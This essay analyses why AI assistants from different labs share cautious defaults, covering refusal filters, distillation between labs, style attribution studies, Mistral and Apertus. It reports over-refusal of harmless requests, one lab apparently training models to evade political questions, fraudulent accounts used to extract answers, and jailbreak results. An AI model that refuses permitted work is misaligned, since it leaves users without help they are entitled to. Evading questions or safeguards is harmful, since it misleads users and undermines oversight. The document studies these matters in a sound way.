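| Model | Unsafe answers | Rejections |
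|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

The filter accounts for about four-fifths of the rejections in the R1 service. R1 rejects questions a third as often as GPT-4o without the filter, but considerably more often than GPT-4o with it. DeepSeek's service is thus much more cautious than the weights it gives away, as the commercial explanation predicts, because the public holds DeepSeek responsible for its own service but not for what others do with the weights.

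Chinese law regulates public services but not the publication of weights, so it gives DeepSeek the same incentive. A better test would compare DeepSeek's filter with those of American companies that host the same weights. These companies have commercial reasons for caution but don't have to follow Chinese rules. In the Oversight Board's study of political speech, the cloud providers' filters were optional, which suggests that some business customers want them and others don't.

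Copyright is a clearer example of commercial caution. On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 without the filter and 89.3 with it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on the test to its handling of intellectual property. For example, R1 will write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Few people think it immoral to read a song's lyrics, so fear of a lawsuit is the most likely reason for a service to refuse to supply them.

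Changes after public pressure are harder to interpret. xAI loosened Grok's instructions after a poor SpeechMap result, and Anthropic's and Google's models became much more willing to discuss contested subjects after The Future of Free Speech criticised them in 2024. But caution can also change because a lab finds a better method. OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and the other to give the most helpful safe answer. The second gave more helpful answers and was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, though the developers' motives were the same for both models.

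### Commercial reasons to be permissive

Companies also profit from models that refuse less, which is an objection to the commercial explanation for caution. Alibaba's researchers write that blanket refusals "harm user experience", and DeepSeek's researchers praise Claude 3.7 Sonnet for combining few rejections with reasonable safety. DeepSeek also found that evaluators preferred V4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro for everyday Chinese writing, mainly because Gemini's own style sometimes overrode what the user had asked for. If commercial interest can explain both cautious and permissive models, it may not explain why a model is one rather than the other.

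The commercial explanation makes firmer predictions if we treat caution as a trade-off. Suppose a direct answer is worth b more to the company than a cautious one, but has a probability p of causing an incident that costs L. Caution pays when p × L is greater than b. If b is one cent and L is a million dollars, caution pays when p is above one in 100 million. A company should therefore be more cautious on subjects where an incident would cost more, and less cautious as its models make fewer errors.

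This fits several differences within companies and between subjects. DeepSeek filters its own service more heavily than its weights. Medical disclaimers became rarer as models grew more accurate. Nearly all the models in the Oversight Board's test usually refused to justify political violence.

The commercial explanation fits the differences between companies much less well. Google is far larger than Anthropic and depends on advertising, so it seems to have more to lose from a scandal, but Gemini accepted more of the contentious prompts than Claude did. Grok accepted all of them, although its maker is tied to X, a social network that sells advertising. Anthropic's business customers might be unusually nervous, or Grok's users might pay for boldness, but without an independent measure of b and L, such guesses would fit any result. The views of the people who run each lab could explain the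 same differences.

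## Copying from American models

A lab with no motive for caution can still end up with a cautious assistant if it trains on answers from a model that another company deliberately made cautious. Anthropic and the American government have accused most of the leading Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. If they are right, some of the resemblance between Chinese and American assistants comes from choices that a few American companies made, and is poor evidence that the Chinese labs made the same choices independently.

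### How one model trains another

In distillation, a lab collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It saves the teacher's answers, discards the wrong or unusable ones, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest word by word. For a prompt x and an answer with the words y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

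Here P is the probability that the student assigns to each word, given the prompt and the words before it. "Distillation" originally referred only to training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for that, so labs now train on the teacher's text alone.

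The formula doesn't separate skill from manner. Suppose a teacher's answer to a programming question has 100 words. Sixty of them fix the bug, and the other 40 warn that the cause may lie elsewhere, suggest running the tests and offer more help. Every word counts equally in the loss, so the student learns to write both parts.

A student model trained on a teacher's answers about software bugs is less likely to pick up the teacher's opinions, because those answers don't cover topics such as divorce. The teacher's answers to prompts about family letters, customer complaints or short stories contain more judgments about what is fair or harmful. A lab can also have the teacher grade the student's answers. Reinforcement learning then moves the student towards answers the teacher grades highly, even if the student never trains on text the teacher wrote.

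There is good evidence that a model trained on another model's answers keeps its teacher's style through later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each word of a model's answers with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five. "A doctor can help you" and "A lawyer must warn him" then look identical, so the counts reflect sentence structure rather than topic. The researchers studied two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model, and twelve later versions that other developers had trained further, ten of them without new answers from R1. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both conversational and mathematical prompts, but not of the two original Qwen models before they were trained on R1's answers. Jang and colleagues did not test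 whether opinions also persist.

Very little copied text is enough to leave a trace. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable a teacher model's answers were under the student model than under an earlier version of the student. In a test on a small Qwen model, this measure identified the right teacher among four candidates after 32 training examples. But a statistical test can detect changes that no user would notice, so 32 answers may be far too few to give a model a new manner.

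### Ten labs and one teacher

If ten labs each independently tossed a coin to decide whether their assistant would tell patients to see a doctor, all ten would include the advice one time in 1,024. If all ten do include it, chance is a poor explanation, and a shared commercial motive looks like a good one.

Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the teacher gives the advice. Each of the ten labs then has an even chance of copying the teacher, and otherwise tosses its own coin. If the teacher gives the advice, each lab does so with probability 0.75, and all ten do with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. The teacher gives the advice half the time, so the overall chance that all ten labs give it is about 0.028, or one in 36. That is nearly 29 times the chance without copying, even though half of the labs, on average, still decide for themselves.

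Scores on a scale have the same problem. Let each lab's score be half the teacher's and half what the lab would have scored on its own, and let all these underlying scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the ten labs' average is

√(0.5² × 100 + 0.5² × 100/10) ≈ 5.2 points.

The average score of ten independent labs would have a standard error of 3.2 points. For ten labs that copy from the same teacher model, it would be 5.2, which fewer than four independent labs could match. Adding labs hardly helps, because the teacher's contribution never averages out. Even a hundred such labs would be only as informative as just under four independent ones. A researcher who didn't know about the copying would also be overconfident, because the ten scores would differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 5 points, giving a calculated standard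 error of 1.6.

### What Anthropic and the American government report

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

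MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Answers to such requests contain far more code and planning than advice or moral opinion, so even millions of them might contain little of what makes an assistant cautious.

DeepSeek's requests were fewer but more relevant to defaults. Some had Claude grade answers against criteria, which could pass on Claude's preferences. Others asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these alternatives for training its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. If so, Claude helped write the evasions of DeepSeek's models, which might be one reason some Chinese refusals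 are as polite and cautious as any other assistant's.

The American government made broader accusations in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun, another Shanghai lab, of extracting billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and says the Chinese government probably knew.

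Several of the abilities on the agencies' list involve conversation and prose. For DeepSeek, these include answering questions, coaching and assisting users, legal work, and creative and occupational writing. For Alibaba, the list includes customer-service dialogue as well as software engineering. The advisory therefore gives better evidence than Anthropic's post does that labs copied the kinds of answers that show an assistant's manner. The agencies also name GPT-4o as the teacher model for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and Claude Fable 5 as the teacher model for its Kimi K3.

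The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those models. DeepSeek continued to update V3 that year, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and used its post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Both points are reasons to look for evidence in the models themselves, though neither shows that the accusations are false.

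DeepSeek had partly answered the American accusations in its paper on R1. It wrote that it had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from those models. Its answer covers pretraining, while the accusations mostly concern post-training.

### How much the copying could change

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the Chinese labs' development. Interconnects, whose author worked on the American model Olmo 3, had earlier responded to Anthropic's post by arguing that the effect was much smaller. It said that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a model such as DeepSeek's V4, and were probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

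According to the newsletter, the other two labs' use matters more. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since the example answers used to train Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens. But training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. The best models also depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's.

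These arguments concern skill and apply less well to manner. A lab might need billions of tokens to teach a model to program, but far fewer to make it end its answers with an offer of help. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase the effects of earlier training, since the sentence patterns Jang and colleagues tracked survived it. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

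Refusals probably spread less easily than phrasing. A lab that wants working code will usually discard any answer that declines to write it before training, so Anthropic expects models trained on another model's answers to lose that model's safeguards. Copying therefore explains shared phrasing better than shared refusals, unless a lab deliberately collects refusals, as DeepSeek may have done for Chinese politics.

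### Naming the lab behind a text

If Chinese models had copied a particular American model, their writing might resemble that model's more than other models'. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this by having 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed each text to five leading models and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates or access to the web.

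Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for almost all of them. Across the other eight labs, Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time, Opus 5.5 20% and Argon 12%. The other two detectors, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attributed nearly every text to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The 35% combines very different results. The detectors attributed most of Mistral's texts to Mistral. The three best correctly identified 92%, 64% and 73% of those by Mistral Large 3. Results for the Chinese labs depended on the age of the model. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right lab for texts by an older and a newer model from each lab. Each model wrote about 75 texts.

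| Lab | Older model | Right lab | Newer model | Right lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 93% | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B (April 2026) | 89% | Qwen3.8 27B (August 2026) | 1% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (December 2025) | 67% | V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | 15% |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | 26% | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | 100% |
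| Google | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 100% | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 100% |

Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, so it contains no text from the newer models. Fable 5.2 still recognised the new American models from their resemblance to older ones, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain its zeros on the new Chinese models. Those models evidently no longer wrote like their predecessors. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of those by Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

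Some of these answers were guesses. A detector that doesn't recognise a model may name a famous lab, and when Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time. So Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most of the open-weight models whose texts the detectors attributed to Claude, they cited few of the features that distinguish Claude's writing.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in both models' texts as in Claude's, and Argon also noted the same spaces around dashes. These features were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM texts. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several features of GPT's writing in Qwen3.8 Max's texts, and few or none of Claude's. A statistical comparison of style that didn't rely on the detectors showed the same shifts.

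For Kimi K3, then, both the agencies' accusation and the style of the texts point to Claude. The evidence on MiniMax is less consistent. Anthropic attributed more exchanges to it than to the other two labs combined, but the detectors classified most of the texts by its M3 and M3.1 Flash as GPT's. MiniMax may have copied Claude's coding but not its prose, and Desai and colleagues cite the advisory as evidence that it also distilled GPT-5. In either case, the number of exchanges with a teacher model is a poor guide to how the student model will write.

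Copying also happens among American labs. The detectors classified most Grok 4.7 texts as GPT's, and Elon Musk has testified that his company "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, so American models aren't fully independent data points either.

The study also suggests that American models don't share a single manner. According to the detectors' explanations, GPT hedges its claims and points out gaps in the evidence, Claude treats opposing views charitably, and Gemini uses more intensifiers and clichés. A model trained on Claude's outputs should therefore differ in manner from one trained on GPT's. These descriptions are based on stories and journalism, though, and might not hold when the models answer users' questions, such as one about a rash.

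Medical disclaimers offer a rough check on copying. In the November 2026 audit of answers to patients, they became rare in Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, the same versions whose prose resembles an American lab's. But Google's rate fell just as steeply while its prose remained recognisably its own, so the whole field may have been dropping disclaimers. Kimi K2.6 and K3 both advised nearly all patients to see a professional, so that habit predates the change in Kimi's prose.

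### Web text, shared methods and copies of copies

Pretraining text can also make models alike, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot output. An early attempt to measure distillation, now mostly of historical interest, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of distillation from those of pretraining text. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, January 2025) used a language model to score, from 1 to 5, how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.90 for Mistral Large 2, 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 3.72, so not all Chinese models resembled GPT-4o unusually closely.

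Lee and colleagues also used adversarial prompts to try to make models misstate their identity, for example by claiming to be Claude. Llama 3.1 70B falsely identified itself as another known model in 29% of attempts before post-training and 8% after. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 21% and 0%. They took this to mean that models are more distilled before post-training.

Chatbot output on the web explains the result at least as well. Before post-training, a model has not learned its own name and continues a conversation with the kind of text found on web pages, many of which include a chatbot introducing itself. A lab that has never prompted Claude can therefore end up with a model that claims to be Claude.

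Web text is a less convincing explanation for the changes of 2026, because it would tend to make all labs' models gradually more alike. But Fable 5.2 recognised 77% of the texts by Kimi K2.6, from April, and none of those by K3, from July, while the three big American labs remained easy to tell apart. Shared training methods have the same problem. They might make all assistants more careful or their prose denser, but they don't explain why a Moonshot model would adopt Claude's punctuation. Web text and shared methods more plausibly explain the broad likeness between models, such as the similar answers that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o gave to open-ended prompts.

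A lab can also pick up an American habit indirectly. Rawat and colleagues' method identified DeepSeek's R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top. If both findings are right, habits could have passed from OpenAI to DeepSeek and then to Alibaba, giving three apparently separate cases a single source.

The method even ranked R1 and the earlier QwQ as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model. But the researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, and they consider that result highly uncertain and all of these real-world cases preliminary. In another test, on models that DeepSeek had openly trained on R1's output, the method failed completely when it had R1's final answers without its reasoning. Many of the American models that Chinese labs are accused of copying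 don't show their full reasoning, which makes the method less reliable for testing those accusations. One of its inventors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying.

### What copying does to each explanation

Copying weakens evidence from similarities much more than evidence from differences. Training on American answers can make a Chinese model resemble an American one, but it is unlikely to have caused their disagreements about Taiwan or Xinjiang. If anything, the models would differ more if each lab had worked alone.

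Copying weakens the commercial explanation most, because the best evidence for it was that many sellers had arrived at the same manner. If Kimi K3's manner came from Claude, it reflects what Anthropic wanted from a product. Moonshot's choice to sell a model with that manner is some evidence that caution suits its business too. But Moonshot may have kept the manner only because removing it takes effort, so this is much weaker evidence than an independent decision would be.

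Chinese models could have learned their American-like values from the answers of Claude and GPT, so those values are no longer an objection to the American-opinion explanation. There is less evidence that models copy values this way than that they copy style. Models trained on another model's answers do inherit its sentence patterns and punctuation, and it is a reasonable guess that they inherit its moral opinions too.

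Earlier models, whose writing was more distinct, provide a partial test. Haslett and colleagues found American-like values in Chinese models released in 2025 or earlier, including versions of Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Fable 5.2 attributed 80% of one Qwen3 model's texts to Alibaba and 57% of one Kimi K2 model's texts to Moonshot. Peng and colleagues found no clear regional difference in party politics among models from 2023 and 2024. The resemblance in values and politics therefore predates the change in prose style, so the copying behind Kimi K3 can't have caused that resemblance.

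Earlier copying could still have shaped the Chinese assistants' defaults. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024 and report that Moonshot used GPT-4o's answers for Kimi K2. ChatGPT's answers had also been accumulating on the web since the end of 2022. A clean test would need a Chinese assistant trained only on text written before the end of 2022 and on example answers and ratings produced by the lab's own staff.

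## Mistral and other labs outside China and the United States

French and Canadian companies sell assistants, but their governments don't require those assistants to defend official positions. Their models should therefore allow a cleaner comparison with American ones than Chinese models do. French law bans some speech, such as Holocaust denial and incitement to racial hatred, but these bans don't require a company's model to take particular positions on French history or territory. The European Union's AI Act also covers American companies that sell in Europe.

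But Mistral isn't fully independent of the United States. Its founders came from Google's DeepMind and Meta, American venture capital firms were among its early investors, and Microsoft and Amazon sell access to its models. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) note in *Do language models favor their home countries?* that Mistral won't comment on its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much American text it uses. Copying seems less of a problem, since the detectors that misidentified Kimi K3 as Claude correctly attributed most of Mistral's texts to Mistral.

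### Safety as an optional extra

Mistral has left much of its safety handling outside the model. When it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it wrote that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms. In the accompanying paper, it offered developers a short system prompt with instructions to be respectful and truthful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's own test. API customers could add the prompt by switching on one setting.

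In November 2024 Mistral also began offering a moderation service, a filter that developers can add to their products. Its categories include hate, violence and self-harm, but also medical, legal and financial advice. The developer decides what to do with flagged text.

It is harder to establish what Mistral trains into the weights. Its recipe for Ministral 3 has no safety stage, and Large 3 scored 98% on SpeechMap, which both suggest that Mistral restricts its models only lightly in training.

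A commercial motive could also produce this arrangement. A bank that offers Mistral's model to its customers bears most of the risk of a bad answer, so it may prefer to set its own limits. A company that sells mainly to such businesses can profit from a permissive model with a separate filter. If this motive explains the arrangement, Mistral's own consumer app should be more cautious than its weights run alone, just as DeepSeek's service is more cautious than DeepSeek's weights.

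### French opinions or noise

The oddest political answers from a Mistral model appear in a January 2026 study of disputes mostly outside American politics. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, using three wordings of each question and taking the majority answer as the model's stance. Mistral's model sided with Russia on Crimea, while the other eight sided with Ukraine. It also supported the Chinese government on two of the five questions about China, those on governing Tibet and building artificial islands.

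These answers don't seem to reflect a French point of view. France has never recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea. It does regard Tibet as part of China, but so does the United States, and Google's Gemini gave the same answer on Tibet as Mistral's model.

The model was also the chat version of Mistral 7B from 2023, which the researchers compared with models as recent as GPT-5. On 11 of the 24 issues, at least one of its three answers contradicted the others. Suppose the model has a usual side on every issue and departs from it with the same probability q each time. Its three answers then disagree with probability 3q(1 − q). Setting this equal to 11/24 gives a q of about 0.19. The probability that the majority lands on the side the model usually rejects is

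3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.09

Over 24 issues, that would happen about twice. The model's answers on Tibet and the artificial islands both split two to one, so chance could easily explain them.

The Crimea result is harder to dismiss, because all three answers favoured Russia. Still, with this much noise, at least one of the 24 issues would get a unanimous wrong answer by chance about one time in seven. The wording may also have contributed, since "Who owns Crimea?" can mean who controls it, and Russia does. One of the study's later prompts gave a short argument for each side and asked instead who should own it. When the researchers tried three further methods on the model, its stance on Crimea changed under two of them.

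Those methods were adding an argument against the model's stance, adding arguments for both sides, and reversing the question. Across all 24 issues, they changed the Mistral model's stance in 30 of 72 cases, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 4 for GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B is half a year newer than the Mistral model but about the same size, so small size alone doesn't explain the Mistral model's instability.

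A later, much larger Mistral model also answered differently depending on the language. In the Swiss referendum test, Barmettler gave it the same 48 proposals in the country's four national languages. It voted yes on 17% of them in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no votes would reduce the Romansh yes rate to about 48%. The model gave the same answer in every language on half of the proposals, compared with 58% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 98% for GPT-5.4.

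The model's French and German votes were almost equally negative. If it held French political views, one might expect them to show most clearly in French. Grok also tends to vote no, so the tendency isn't distinctively French either. Cohere's Command A, the only Canadian model in the test, behaved more typically. It approved half of the proposals in German and was consistent across languages on 77% of proposals.

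Chang and colleagues tested more directly for bias towards the home country. In March 2025 they had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on subjects such as human rights and the economy. Mistral's model didn't rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did. All four rated Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin unfavourably. Only DeepSeek's model showed some sign of home bias. It rated Xi Jinping much higher than the other three did, though still below Macron.

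Mistral's model and Grok gave the United Nations the least favourable ratings. Mistral's French origin is unlikely to explain its rating, since France holds a permanent seat on the Security Council. These ratings may not match the models' ordinary answers, because each model was prompted to play a political respondent and reply only in numbers.

In Ozerov's comparison, Mistral's current flagship ranked among the American models on the subject of China. These results give little sign of a French outlook. The differences from American models mostly look like instability or an effect of language, as when Mistral Medium, answering in Chinese, denied the existence of the Xinjiang camps.

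### A public model with a written charter

Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, none of which sells an assistant. It can therefore help test both main explanations of assistant defaults. The commercial one predicts that Apertus will show little caution, and the one based on the makers' opinions predicts that it will express Swiss views. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, document its training data, about 60% of which is in English, and publish the charter of values that guided its later training. Researchers can therefore trace where its habits came from, which they can't do with Claude or Qwen.

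The charter prescribes much the same manner as a company would. Its first article requires every response to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", the formula that Anthropic's researchers chose in 2021. Other articles tell the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid taking sides too soon. The model must not give licensed advice on medicine, law or finance, and should refer people to qualified professionals. Universities can evidently want hedges and referrals even when they have nothing to sell. But they can still worry about liability, and two of the project's advisers came from a Swiss law firm.

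Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter's 11 articles. Among those who had an opinion, agreement averaged 97% and was lowest, at 93%, for the article on professional advice. This is unsurprising because few people would object to clear answers or respectful language in the abstract. When respondents ranked the articles, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first. The article on building consensus and deciding things locally, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss, ranked among the lowest. The survey therefore shows that Swiss people accept these principles, but it doesn't show that the principles are distinctively Swiss.

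Of the roughly 4.2 million example conversations used to train Apertus, 226 concerned the charter, while nearly 300,000 came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The team deleted examples that contained names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", partly to keep Apertus from taking on other models' style, but this filter can miss ChatGPT answers that have its style and contain none of those names.

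For the next stage, Llama and Qwen models generated many of the candidate answers. A reward model built on Llama scored the answers to ordinary questions. For controversial questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was given the charter and rated how well each answer followed it, from 1 to 9. These ratings therefore depended on a Chinese model's interpretation of principles written by Swiss researchers.

### Caution without a product

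The first Apertus report compares Apertus with commercial models on HarmBench, a publicly available safety test. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer when a user asked for one directly, without tricks to get around their safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | European research consortium | 5.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | American non-profit | 9.7% |
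| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 10.3% |
| Salamandra 7B | Spanish public supercomputing centre | 10.3% |
| Minerva 7B | Italian university | 23.8% |
| Teuken 7B | German research project | 53.3% |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi government agency | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% |

Five of the six research models at the top gave fewer harmful answers than Meta's or Google's model. The Saudi model gave the fewest, though one model is little evidence about the Gulf. Some of the smaller models may have been unable to write a usable harmful answer, and HarmBench covers serious requests, not everyday hedging. Still, these figures provide no evidence that noncommercial developers build less cautious models.

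Apertus did much worse when the test included jailbreak attempts. Its rate of harmful responses across all of HarmBench was 31.9%, against 10.6% for Qwen2.5. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had decided not to train it to resist such attempts, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. They left that protection to whoever deploys the model, much as Mistral does.

The second version gives better evidence about what training does, because *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) follows the model from one stage to the next. In one stage, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, another Qwen model scored them for helpfulness alone, and training favoured the best answer over the worst. The model's score on a test of agreement with the charter still rose by 22.5 points.

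A separate stage then trained the model on the charter itself. The model answered a prompt, and Qwen compared the answer with the charter and suggested improvements. With these suggestions added to the prompt, the model recalculated the probability of each word in its original answer. Training then moved the model towards giving those same probabilities without the suggestions. This raised the charter score by another 9.9 points, less than half the earlier gain.

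Most of the Swiss charter's requirements thus seem to match what a Chinese model already rates as helpful. If the model that scored the charter test favours the same answers as Qwen, that would explain some of the agreement. The team also found that Apertus followed the charter more closely when it criticised its own answers, but its mathematics performance fell by about 3%, so they kept Qwen as the critic. They released the larger 70-billion-parameter model without the charter stage.

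Xu and colleagues also report that these stages made both models "markedly more cautious", with a sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The team had no commercial product to protect and had reason to avoid such refusals, since the first report warned that too much emphasis on safety would make the model less useful. Ordinary training methods can evidently produce excess caution even when the developer does not want it.

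That weakens the claim that each lab's caution reflects its own commercial interests. Apertus's caution could still have a commercial origin, because it learned from ChatGPT's conversations and Qwen's judgments, and companies had shaped both models. It could also have picked up American opinion from the same data or from the English-language web.

Apertus makes it possible to separate these routes by experiment. Its developers have released the data, the code and a copy of the model after each main stage of training. Researchers could repeat the later training without the ChatGPT conversations, or with a different judge, and count the hedges, disclaimers and refusals each time. They could check the model's politics just as easily. Barmettler compared models with Swiss politicians but didn't include a Swiss model.
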